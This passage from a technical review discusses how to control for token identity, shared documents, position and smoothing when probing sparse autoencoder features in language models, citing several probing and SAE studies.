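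Tests for topic need a second baseline. A count table can't predict the topic from "the", which is equally common in every subject, but the activation at "the" also contains information about earlier words. A classifier that counts all the words so far and ignores their order shows how well vocabulary predicts the topic at the same point in the text. A five-feature probe may be less accurate than this classifier and still be informative, since the classifier has thousands of inputs. Limiting the classifier to the five most useful words makes the comparison fairer.

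### Words held out of training

Researchers normally keep test documents out of training, but the same words still appear in both sets. They can also divide the vocabulary, so that the probe trains on some words and is tested only on others. A feature that fires only on "photosynthesis" then doesn't help the probe classify "respiration". The feature-selection step has to exclude the test words too, or it will pick features that fire only on those words.

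Holding out all forms of a word together is best, because a probe trained on "enzyme" can easily classify "enzymes". Some grammatical classes are too small to divide. English has only three articles, and holding out "the" removes most of their occurrences. The method therefore works best for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

Success on new words rules out memorising, but it doesn't show that the features reflect the sentence. A probe can classify "carefully" as an adverb from its ending, or "otter" as a noun because its vector resembles that of "badger". In the results above, fastText vectors beat word identity by a quarter of a bit even though they contain no information about the sentence.

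### Control tasks and selectivity

A control task measures how easily a probe could succeed by learning a label for each word separately. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) constructs one for part of speech.

1. Give every word in the vocabulary one random tag, drawn with the frequencies of the real tags.
2. Relabel the whole text, so that each word carries its random tag wherever it appears.
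3. Train the same kind of probe on the new labels and score it on test text.
4. Subtract this score from the score on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

If "cat" is randomly assigned the adverb tag, it keeps that tag in every sentence. Grammatical information can't help predict the tag, so the probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag. Even a probe that does this perfectly can only guess the tags of words absent from training. If 95 per cent of test tokens are words seen in training and 10 per cent of guesses are correct, the highest expected accuracy is 95.5 per cent.

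Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model with two layers that use context. The scores below are percentages for the first of these layers.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score equally well on the real tags, but the large network could have achieved its score mostly by memorising. Cutting it to ten hidden units barely lowered its score on the real tags but lowered its score on the random ones much more. Dropout, a popular way to regularise neural networks, did not reliably help.

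The layers also ranked differently on selectivity than on accuracy. With a linear probe, the first layer had higher accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer and that the probe uses this to predict their tags. An untrained version of the network had an accuracy of 96.3 per cent, nearly as high as the second layer's, but a selectivity of only 20.6.

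#### An invented comparison of two dictionaries

The same reversal can happen with feature dictionaries. In this invented example, researchers train the same dense probe on two dictionaries.

| Dictionary | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

A has higher accuracy, but B has clearly higher selectivity. Individual words are much easier to identify from A's features, so A's accuracy is weaker evidence of grammatical information. A may still contain everything B does, along with word identity, so these results don't show that B has more grammatical information.

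Suppose one token in ten has a tag other than its word's usual one, as "man" does in "The sailors man the boat". B's overall score of 0.88 could come from 0.90 on the usual tags and 0.70 on the unusual ones. A's 0.92 could come from 0.967 and 0.50, which would make B better at using context. It could also come from 0.944 and 0.70, in which case A would match B on the unusual tags and beat it on the usual ones. Selectivity is the same in both cases, so researchers need to score the unusual tags separately.

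A control task adds little information when the probe is very small. Five feature values cannot encode random tags for thousands of words, so the control score will be low for almost any dictionary. That score depends heavily on which tags are assigned to a few very common words, such as "the". Repeating the random assignment several times shows how much the score varies.

#### Objections and replies

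Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it has a single tag in the control task. They also note that the ideal probe for such a task needs no training, because it can look up each word's label. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing ones that memorise poorly, although memorising words is a normal part of knowing a language. They prefer to use the most accurate probe available.

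This argument is stronger against using selectivity to choose a probe than against using it to compare dictionaries, as here. When the same probe is used for two dictionaries, a difference in control scores reflects how easily that probe can identify words from each dictionary.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its method, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a representation can carry the information needed to predict random labels. This is correct, since any representation that identifies the word also determines its random tag. A control score therefore depends on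 both the dictionary and the probe, which is a problem when measuring the probe's own capacity but necessary when testing for token identity.

A more practical objection is that selectivity depends on the probe's settings, as the two neural networks in the table show. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) propose counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations, including the bits that describe the probe. A probe that memorises thousands of words takes more bits to describe, so memorising adds to the total even when accuracy is high. They report that this measure doesn't need the tuning Hewitt and Liang used to make their probes selective.

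A control task can also keep the ambiguity that Pimentel and colleagues want. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to a different confound, a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching a state from the chain into the model succeeds, and patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain. One control gives every position a fixed random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves that position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one language model and 0.263 for another.

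The word-level equivalent is to shuffle the real tags among the occurrences of each word, separately in the training and test sets. "Love" is still a noun as often as before, but its tag no longer depends on the sentence. A probe trained on the shuffled tags can do no better than predict each word's most common tag, so the gap between its score and the score on the real tags measures what the features add from context.

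### Information beyond the word

A related approach is to measure how much a representation reveals about a label beyond what the word reveals. Pimentel and colleagues define a control function $\mathbf{c}$, which strips a representation $R$ down to the identity of its word. Let $H$ be the uncertainty that remains about the label $T$, as in the table of word vectors. The gain is the amount by which this uncertainty falls when the probe receives the full representation instead of the word alone:

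$$\text{gain} = H(T \mid \mathbf{c}(R)) - H(T \mid R) .$$

With fastText as the control, BERT's gain in English was 0.16 bits for part of speech (4.4 per cent of the original uncertainty) and 0.55 bits for dependency relations (12.2 per cent).

In theory the gain cannot be negative, because processing a representation never adds information. But several measured gains were negative, because probes trained on limited data do not extract all the information. The theory also assumes that the representation determines the word. A sparse dictionary may lose some information about the word, and a simple subtraction then lowers its score even if it preserves everything about the context.

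Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this penalty by giving the word to both probes. Let $B$ be a word vector that ignores context and $\phi(X)$ the representation under test. Their measure is

$$\text{Perf}([B;\, \phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B;\, \mathbf{0}]),$$

where the square brackets join two vectors and the zeros fill the place of the missing representation. The representation only has to contribute what the word vector lacks.

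A hypothetical dictionary shows how subtracting the word-only score differs from conditioning on the word. Half the tokens in a text are nouns and half are verbs. Guessing each word's usual tag is right 90 per cent of the time, and the exceptions are split equally between nouns and verbs. One feature fires when a word that is usually a verb serves as a noun, and another fires in the reverse case. A probe on these two features alone gets every exception right but has to guess on the other tokens, so it scores 0.55. Subtracting the word-only score of 0.90 gives −0.35, which suggests that the dictionary adds nothing to word identity. A probe that also receives the word vector scores 1.00, so the conditional measure is +0.10.

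On ELMo, the usual subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about part of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, which has 12 layers that use context, part-of-speech information appeared to fade in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that only the part already available from the word vector faded. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the word did not change the pattern.

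This method could clarify why pairing each token with a random earlier one lowered the syntax score in the Temporal SAE ablations. The dictionary could have lost grammatical information from the sentence, or it could have become worse at identifying the current word. If the second explanation is correct, the drop in score should mostly disappear once both probes receive the word vector.

Pimentel and colleagues raise a deeper objection to all such measures. If a model gives every sentence a different set of vectors, those vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would then reveal facts about language and nothing about the model. Hewitt and colleagues reply with the example of an encrypted document. It contains the same information about its topic as the original, but no one would call the two equally useful. They therefore measure information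 that a specified family of probes, such as linear ones, can use. For any such family $\mathcal{V}$, the remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that a member of the family can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](Y)\big] .$$

The reply suits feature dictionaries well, because they are meant to make information easier to read and cannot add any. Papers then need to state which family they used.

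### The same word in different senses

Comparing occurrences of a single word removes token identity as a confound. If every token in the test is "the", features that encode only the token's identity are constant, and a topic probe has to use information from earlier in the text. Examples are easy to collect because "the" is common in texts on every subject. For syntax, researchers can use words such as "record" and "play", which are nouns in some sentences and verbs in others.

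*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to word senses. Its test, PS-Eval, has 1,112 pairs of sentences from an existing dataset. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, which has the same sense in half the pairs and different senses in the other half. One pair contrasts the "space" in which astronauts walk with the "space" between someone's teeth. The researchers selected words that are a single token in GPT-2 Small and checked whether the same SAE feature was most active on the word in both sentences.

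| | Same sense | Different senses |
|---|---|---|
| Same top feature | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Different top feature | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Specificity, $TN/(TN+FP)$, is the share of different-sense pairs with different top features. Recall, $TP/(TP+FN)$, is the share of same-sense pairs with the same one. F1 combines recall with precision, $TP/(TP+FP)$:

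$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

SAEs with the original ReLU activation function had the highest F1 scores, followed by JumpReLU, which adds a threshold to each feature, and then TopK. JumpReLU and TopK offer a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error than ReLU, so Minegishi and colleagues conclude that improving this trade-off does not necessarily produce features with a single meaning. Specificity was higher in deeper layers, which fits the idea that a model determines a word's sense gradually.

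F1 and specificity can each be misleading on their own. A dictionary whose top feature always identifies the current token has the same top feature in every pair. Its specificity is 0, but its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. Ranking by F1 can therefore favour the dictionaries this test is meant to detect. Ranking by specificity can favour a dictionary whose top feature changes at random, which would score nearly 1. Accuracy is 0.5 in both cases, so it is a better summary here.

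Looking only at the top feature also makes the test strict. If a feature for the word "space" has the value 10 in both sentences, and a second feature with the value 6 distinguishes the two senses, the dictionary fails the test, although a probe on all the active features would succeed. The SAEs were by default trained on text from the same dataset as the test, so their scores may not carry over to dictionaries trained on general text.

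### Crossing words with positions

Ambiguous words are a limited and unusual part of the vocabulary. Researchers who write their own sentences can instead put every word in every role. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses the frame "the … will … the …", with 77 occupations as subjects and objects and five verbs. "The actor will see the chef" and "The chef will see the actor" contain the same words, so only word order shows who sees whom.

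A crossed design makes it possible to divide a feature's behaviour into separate contributions. Let $z_{wr}$ be its average value on word $w$ in role $r$, and write

$$z_{wr} = \mu + \alpha_w + \beta_r + \gamma_{wr},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_w$ the effect of the word, $\beta_r$ the effect of the role, and $\gamma_{wr}$ whatever is specific to the combination. The following invented features show how the variance divides in a test with two words and two roles.

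| Feature fires with value 4 on | Due to word | Due to role | Due to combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| "chef" in either role | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| any subject | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| "chef" as subject only | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The feature in the last row helps probes for both word identity and role, but it is not a general feature for either. Zhang and McCoy argue that language models represent combinations of word and role systematically. In their account, a representation is a sum of products, $\sum_i \mathbf{f}_i \otimes \mathbf{r}_i$, where $\mathbf{f}_i$ is a vector for a word and $\mathbf{r}_i$ is a vector for its role. Representations built this way explained over 90 per cent of the variance in three models designed to embed sentences, and over 60 per cent in three general language models. If they are right, features for particular combinations may reflect how the model works, so learning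 them is not necessarily a flaw in the dictionary.

For the general language models, Zhang and McCoy took the representation at the full stop, after the model has processed the whole sentence. The current token is then the same in every example, so it cannot help a probe predict any label. But if all the sentences share one frame, a word's role still matches its position, so the design also needs sentences such as "The chef is the one the actor will see", where the object comes first. Researchers can also withhold some combinations of word and role from training. If "chef" appears only as a subject in the training set and only as an object in the test set, a probe that relies on the word will get the role wrong.

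#### Averaging over sentences with the same structure

A more elaborate method tries to remove word meaning from the activations themselves. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021), in *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, wanted to find out which parts of GPT-2's activations predict brain activity in people listening to stories. For each sentence, they generated others with the same grammatical structure but different words. "The cat is on the mat", for example, might give "This boat floats near the shore". They treated the activation for each sentence $w_i$ as a shared syntactic part plus a remainder specific to the sentence, and took the average:

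$$\overline{\Psi}_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\overline{\psi} + \mathbf{z}_{w_i}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; \overline{\psi} \quad \text{as } k \to \infty .$$

If the remainders are independent and have mean zero, averaging them over $k$ sentences divides their typical size by $\sqrt{k}$, so averaging over 100 sentences reduces it to a tenth.

Caucheteux and colleagues checked the method with a linear model. From the averaged activations, the model could still predict part of speech and syntactic tree depth, but not word frequency, word vectors or the semantic category of content words, which it could predict from the original activations. The check matters because generated sentences may share more than grammar. If the generator fills most subject positions with people, the averaged activations will still encode "person", which could be mistaken for syntax.

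The same procedure can work for a dictionary, as long as researchers average the feature values rather than the activations. An SAE's encoder is not linear, so the features of an average activation can differ from the average of the features. Subtracting the average leaves a remainder that Caucheteux and colleagues call semantic, but it includes everything that isn't shared structure, including the identity of each word.

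### Testing features one at a time

The controls so far concern a whole dictionary or a probe. A feature-level test asks whether an individual feature responds to a particular word.

#### Token injection

Ma and colleagues examined features that other researchers might call reasoning features. They kept the 100 features whose activity differed most between step-by-step solutions and ordinary web text, as measured by Cohen's $d$ (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation). For each feature, they found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most strongly and added a few of them to the web text. In one version, they put three such tokens at the start of a passage. In others, they scattered the tokens through the passage, replaced existing words with them, inserted phrases of two or three tokens, or inserted tokens together with the context that usually precedes them.

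They repeated this in 22 configurations, covering different models, layers and reasoning datasets. In each configuration, between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became significantly more active, with a $d$ of at least 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect. In the 14 configurations of the main results, between 23 and 66 of the 100 features showed a large effect, with a $d$ of at least 0.8.

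The test is lenient in two other ways. Each feature is classified by whichever kind of insertion had the strongest effect. Its activity score is its highest value anywhere in the passage, so one response to one inserted word can be enough to classify it. Scoring the feature only on the original words that follow an insertion would show whether it responds to a change in the passage or just to the inserted word.

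For the features that did not respond, Ma and colleagues used another language model to search for counterexamples, such as text without reasoning that activates the feature and paraphrased reasoning that does not. They analysed 248 features this way and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. They do not rule out such features, since information about reasoning could be distributed across many features or mixed with verbal cues.

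#### Single-token features

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched whole dictionaries for features that respond to one word and its variants. They took the 20 tokens that activate a feature most strongly and computed two scores. The gap ratio compares the two highest values, $v_1$ and $v_2$:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1} .$$

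Lexical purity is the share of the 20 places that belong to the most frequent word, counting variants such as "Park" and "parks" together. The standard thresholds are a gap of at least 0.3 and a purity of at least 0.6, and the token must be a complete word. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 24,576 features each.

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Complete words only | Features found | Share of one layer's width | Share of all 12 layers |
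|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | no | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | no | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

Cho and colleagues report a figure of 1.48 per cent, but they divide the number of features from all 12 layers by the size of a single layer. The 364 features make up 0.12 per cent of all the features examined. The first layer contains 331 of them, or 1.35 per cent of that layer's features, and the other 11 layers contain 33 in total.

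The choice of thresholds matters more than the choice of denominator. Requiring complete words removed over 90 per cent of the candidates. The gap ratio can also exclude obvious cases, because a feature that responds equally to "follow" and "Follow" has a gap of zero. A second detection method compares each feature's direction with the vectors of individual tokens, without using the feature's activity. It found single-token features at rates of 0.92 to 0.99 per cent in most of the dictionaries tested at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. But this method only accepts features in the top 1 per cent of their layer by gap ratio, so the similar rates are weak evidence of how common these features are.

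#### Why the two figures differ

The 45 to 90 per cent from token injection and the 1.48 per cent for single-token features measure different quantities. Ma and colleagues started with 100 features chosen because they distinguish two kinds of text, whereas Cho and colleagues searched entire dictionaries. They also used different models, and Ma and colleagues focused on middle and late layers, where strict single-token features were very rare in GPT-2 Small.

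The criteria differ even more. Token injection tests whether a few words are enough to activate a feature, while the single-token test requires one word to dominate the feature's strongest responses. A feature that fires equally on "wait", "but" and "let" passes the first test but fails the second, as does a feature for articles that fires on "a", "an" and "the". A dictionary with almost no single-token features can therefore still consist largely of features that depend only on the current token.

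A more general measure is the share of a feature's variance that token identity explains. Researchers can compute the feature's average value for each token on one set of documents, then test how well those averages predict its values on another. Using the same documents for both steps would inflate the score, because a token that occurs only once matches its own average perfectly. The articles feature would score close to 100 per cent, and a feature that stays on throughout biology passages would score much lower.

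### When the word is part of the concept

None of these controls shows that a feature that responds to particular words is wrong. "The" is an article in nearly every sentence, and a feature that fires on "a", "an" and "the" identifies articles almost perfectly. If researchers subtract each token's average value from every feature before probing, the article feature becomes zero everywhere and the dictionary appears to have lost a grammatical category. Topics have the same problem, since a biology feature should respond to words like "enzyme" and "chromosome". Ma and colleagues likewise stress that verbal cues and reasoning often occur together and are not opposites.

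Features for single words can also affect the model's output. Cho and colleagues removed these features one at a time and measured the model's score for the corresponding word. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, the score fell significantly more than when they removed comparable features. A control that discards all word identity would also discard this part of the model's computation.

How much of the effect of token identity to remove depends on the claim. Someone using a dictionary to find passages about biology may not mind if its features rely on vocabulary, so the relevant score is the uncorrected one on new documents. Claiming that a feature represents a passage's topic requires more evidence, such as activity on "the" and other neutral words in biology texts, or on biology texts that avoid the usual terms. For a claim about syntax, the most informative tokens are words used outside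 their usual syntactic role. Reporting the score on these tokens alongside the overall score and the token-only baseline shows readers how much the features add beyond word identity, without treating reliance on it as an error.

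## Controlling for shared documents, position and smoothing

Comparing occurrences of the same word stops a probe from relying on the word itself, but it can still use cues from the document. Tokens from one text share a subject, an author, a format and most of their preceding words, and a feature that responds to any of these can look like a topic feature. Treating these tokens as independent examples also overstates the evidence.

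### How many independent examples a test has

In the three-label test, Bhalla and colleagues kept the last 20 tokens of each MMLU question. With 100 questions, such a test would have 2,000 tokens but only about 100 independent observations of topic, because the 20 tokens from each question share a topic label and depend on the same text.

How much this matters for a probe's score depends on how alike its results are within a question. Let $n$ be the number of questions, $m$ the number of tokens from each, and $\rho$ the correlation between two tokens of the same question in whether the probe gets them right. The effective number of examples is

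$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho} .$$

If the probe gets each question entirely right or entirely wrong, $\rho$ is 1 and the 2,000 tokens count as 100 independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they count as 190. Taking 40 tokens from each question instead of 20 would raise the count only to 195, while doubling the number of questions would raise it to 381. Part of speech changes from word to word, so its $\rho$ is usually much lower and extra tokens per question help more.

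### Why a random token split fails for topic

If researchers put a random 80 per cent of the tokens in the training set, each question has about 16 training tokens and four test tokens. The probe can then classify those four using patterns specific to that question, even if nothing it learned applies to other questions on the subject.

Even a linear probe can recognise individual questions. A yes-or-no linear probe on Pythia-160m's 768 activation dimensions can normally fit any labelling of the average activations of 100 questions. Such a probe might score almost as well as before if researchers shuffled the topic labels among whole questions.

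The same error is well documented in brain research. Many studies use a language model's representations to predict brain activity in people who read or listen to text, and treat accurate predictions as a sign that the model resembles the brain. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi et al., 2024) re-examined a dataset in which participants read short passages, with one brain scan per sentence. Earlier studies had assigned sentences to training and test sets at random, so most test sentences had neighbours from the same passage in the training set.

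Feghhi and colleagues built a comparison model with no information about language. It gave each sentence a set of numbers that were similar to those for nearby sentences in the same passage and unrelated to those for sentences in other passages. With random splits, this model predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL, and it accounted for 81.5 and 62.7 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained in the dataset's two experiments.

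Random splits also changed which layers of GPT2-XL scored best. Early and late layers did best with random splits, while middle layers did best when the researchers held out whole passages. Across layers, the two sets of scores had correlations of −0.93 and −0.76. Comparing dictionaries on random splits could therefore favour the one that best identifies individual documents over the one that best represents topics.

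The remedy is to hold out whole documents. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey, recommends defining the split before overlapping excerpts, repeated items or learned preprocessing can link training and test data. For a feature dictionary, this means assigning each document to the training or test set before cutting out its last 20 tokens, then using only the training documents to select features, scale them or compute principal components.

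Splitting by document ID may not be enough to keep the same text out of both training and test sets. Several history questions can quote the same source, and web pages from one site may share menus and standard paragraphs. Texts that overlap in this way need to stay on the same side of the split. The survey also describes an audit of brain datasets that researchers had split by participant, where the new participants in the test set read sentences that had also appeared in training.

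Holding out documents requires several documents per topic. MMLU has 57 subjects, so 100 questions spread evenly across them would give fewer than two per subject. Testing five subjects with 20 questions each is better, and adding more questions is better still.

### A different split for context labels

This remedy doesn't work for a context label, because a held-out question has no trained class. Every question has to supply both training and test tokens.

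Even then, the two sets shouldn't alternate word by word. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for predicting brain activity from language, offers three ways to split a recording: at random, into continuous blocks, or into continuous blocks with the samples near each boundary removed. Random splits gave substantially higher scores than continuous blocks, and removing the samples near the boundaries lowered scores further.

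Researchers could take the last 20 tokens of a question, train a probe on tokens 1 to 8, discard tokens 9 to 12 and test on tokens 13 to 20, then repeat with the two blocks swapped. The gap prevents the probe from succeeding just because neighbouring words belong to the same phrase. The blocks are still not independent, because the model can carry information from the earlier block into the later one, but context labels are meant to capture such information.

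To test context on new documents, researchers can replace the classifier with a comparison of token pairs, which needs no trained class. They take one pair from the same document and another pair from different documents, and measure how often the features are more similar in the same-document pair. If the different documents share a subject, the score also shows how well the features distinguish documents by more than their topic.

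### Templates, headers and position

Holding out documents doesn't remove cues that recur across documents on the same subject. Answer options can be such a cue because their format and typical length vary between exams. Researchers can cut each text off before the options and see how far the score falls. They can also add the same neutral sentence to the end of every question and probe only the tokens in that sentence. Those tokens are identical for all subjects, so the probe has to use information the model carried forward from the question. That information could still concern the question's format, so the two checks work best together.

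Prompt headers are a more serious problem. A common MMLU prompt opens with a line that names the subject. Researchers need to delete this line before running the language model, not just exclude it from the scored tokens, because it can affect every later activation. To measure its influence, they can also put the wrong subject in the header. If an algebra question follows a header about European history and the probe predicts "European history", the prediction comes from the header.

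Token position can also reveal a question's subject. The last 20 tokens of a 60-token algebra question are at positions 41 to 60, while those of a 300-token history question are at positions 281 to 300. The accuracy of a probe that receives only token position and text length shows how well these cues alone predict the subject.

Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length and position within the passage predicted brain activity better on average than any combination of predictors that included an untrained GPT2-XL. Some researchers had taken the untrained model's surprisingly good predictions as a sign that the architecture itself resembles the brain. Sentence length could be read from the model's activations partly because Feghhi and colleagues summed them over each sentence, so longer sentences tended to have larger totals. Summed feature values can reveal a text's length in the same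 way, so a mean is safer when texts differ in length.

It is also possible to estimate the effect of position and subtract it. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) divides the activation at position $t$ of text $c$ into four parts:

$$\mathbf{h}_{c,t} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{pos}_t + \mathbf{ctx}_c + \mathbf{resid}_{c,t} .$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average over all texts and positions, $\mathbf{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ minus $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, $\mathbf{ctx}_c$ is the average of text $c$ minus $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, and the last term is the remainder. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) similarly estimates positional vectors by averaging over many samples.

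Researchers can apply the same formula to a dictionary's feature values and subtract $\mathbf{pos}_t$, estimated from the training documents. But if only history questions reach position 300, the average there comes only from history questions, so subtracting it removes information about the subject. A simpler check is to score the same positions, such as 41 to 60, in every text.

### Natural and shuffled documents

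Shuffled text helps to separate signals that persist through a document from those that persist only within a sentence. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) used it in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* to test how long a feature's signal lasts after the feature fires. Their control joined sentences from the Pile, with no two consecutive sentences from the same document, so that the text was coherent only within each sentence.

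They measured the signal as the projection $p_j$ of the activation onto the decoder direction of feature $j$. The persistence of the feature after $\tau$ tokens is

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid j \text{ fires at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_j]}{\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)} \mid j \text{ fires at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_j]} .$$

A persistence of 1 means the signal is as strong as when the feature fired, and 0 means it is back to its average. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, persistence fell roughly as $\tau^{-\beta}$, where $\tau$ is the number of tokens after firing and $\beta$ was about 0.32 in natural documents and 0.87 to 0.92 in the shuffled text. On these curves, persistence at 64 tokens is 26 per cent of its value at 1 token in natural documents, and 2 or 3 per cent in shuffled text.

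This is clear evidence that ordinary SAE features follow some property that continues through a document. But it doesn't show that the property is topic, or that the features have any memory. Suppose a feature fires on a random tenth of the tokens in biology texts, which make up 1 per cent of a collection, and never fires elsewhere. If the signal is 1 when the feature fires and 0 otherwise, $R_j$ is about 0.10 at every distance in natural text, even though each firing is independent of the last. In shuffled text, $R_j$ drops almost to zero once the sentence ends. A feature for legal formatting or for French would behave the same way. Joining sentences from different documents on one subject would help to separate persistence due to subject from that due to other document properties.

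Luo and colleagues also tested whether earlier feature values help reconstruct later activations. In natural documents, values from one token earlier consistently reduced the reconstruction error, but only by 0.4 to 0.9 per cent. Values from unrelated documents did not reduce it.

### Persistent SAEs

These results led Luo and colleagues to build an SAE whose features can each carry their values forward for a different length of time. The encoder computes sparse values $a_j^{(t)}$ from the current activation, as usual. Each feature then updates a running state:

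$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)} .$$

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states. Training sets the coefficient $\lambda_j$, between 0 and 0.999, along with the rest of the dictionary. If $\lambda_j$ is near 0, the state follows the current token. At 0.9, an old value's contribution halves about every 6.6 tokens. A Persistent SAE can learn which features should be slow, whereas a Temporal SAE reserves a fixed group of features for slow information.

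Most features were fast, with a median coefficient of about 0.13 in Pythia-160m. Luo and colleagues call the top 1 per cent of features by $\lambda_j$ "slow", which is 164 of the 16,384 features. The Persistent SAE explained 93 per cent of the variance in Pythia-160m and 73 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, about the same as the standard designs.

The test of whether the slow states follow subject matter used 100 sequences from MMLU questions on European history, computer security, business ethics, astronomy and abstract algebra. In a t-SNE plot of the last 20 tokens of each sequence, the slow states formed distinct regions for the five subjects, more clearly than raw activations did. BatchTopK features mixed the subjects, and the Temporal SAE's high-level features separated them only partly. The 100 sequences amount to about 20 independent examples per subject.

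Luo and colleagues report smoothness values for the Temporal SAE on Pythia-160m of 0.18 for its high-level group and 0.11 for its low-level group, where lower means smoother. Bhalla and colleagues had reported the opposite order, with 0.09 and 0.17, although the values for Gemma-2-2B are the same in both papers. Luo and colleagues may have swapped two columns, or their retrained Temporal SAE may not have learned slow high-level features on Pythia. In the second case, the Pythia plot would compare the Persistent SAE with a Temporal SAE that did not work as designed.

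The probing test is stronger because Luo and colleagues joined equal-length segments from different subjects, so that the subject changed within each sequence, and held out entire source documents for testing. The probe therefore cannot identify the subject from a property shared by the whole sequence or from a memorised document. On Gemma-2-2B, a probe on the slowest 1 per cent of features reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.83 for all features and 0.56 for a random 1 per cent. Selecting features by $\lambda_j$, which requires no subject labels, worked nearly as well as selecting them with labels.

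In these tests, the order of the subjects should vary between sequences, or position will predict the subject. Position matters especially here because the state starts at zero. If a feature with $\lambda_j = 0.99$ receives a constant value, its state reaches 18 per cent of that value after 20 tokens and 63 per cent after 100, so the size of the state partly indicates how much text came before.

### What smoothing does to similarity

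Luo and colleagues also measured how similar tokens are to each other within and across subjects. They joined one sentence each on college biology, college physics, business ethics, and government and politics, then subtracted the sequence's mean from every feature vector and computed cosine similarities. The gap is the average similarity within a subject minus the average across subjects.

| Features | Values from earlier tokens added | Gap |
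|---|---|---|
| Persistent SAE, slow features, state | yes | 0.57 |
| Temporal SAE, high-level group | no | 0.14 |
| Persistent SAE, slow features before accumulation | no | 0.03 |

The slow features barely distinguish the four sentences until their values are added up over time, and this accumulation produces nearly all of the gap. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the state turns weak local signals into information about the sequence. That may be true, but the gap alone cannot show it, because smoothing makes neighbouring tokens similar whatever the features represent.

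As an extreme case, suppose we give every token a random vector unrelated to its text, then smooth the vectors with the update rule above and $\lambda = 0.9$. Two tokens $k$ positions apart then share part of their history, so their expected similarity is about $0.9^k$. This averages 0.53 over all pairs of tokens in a run of 20, while the average for tokens from separately processed texts is still zero. A plot would show a tight group for each text even though the vectors contain no information about any subject.

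The example slow features that Luo and colleagues list for Gemma-2-2B have coefficients from 0.77 to 0.92, for which the same calculation gives averages between 0.28 and 0.59. These averages are not exactly comparable with those of Luo and colleagues, who subtracted the mean and whose sentences ran consecutively in a single sequence. But smoothing alone could plausibly account for much of the 0.57. Their test also used only one sentence per subject, so it can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the sentence.

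Real features, like almost any representation of text, usually contain some information about the document, and smoothing increases its share of the variance. Suppose 5 per cent of the variance in a set of feature vectors is constant within each document and the rest is independent from token to token. Two tokens from one document then have an average similarity of 0.05. Smoothing with $\lambda = 0.9$ leaves the constant part unchanged but divides the variance of the rest by 19, which raises the average similarity to 0.5, even for tokens far apart in the document. In the four-part formula for position, averaging over a whole text removes the position and remainder terms and leaves $\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{ctx}_c$, a single vector for the document.

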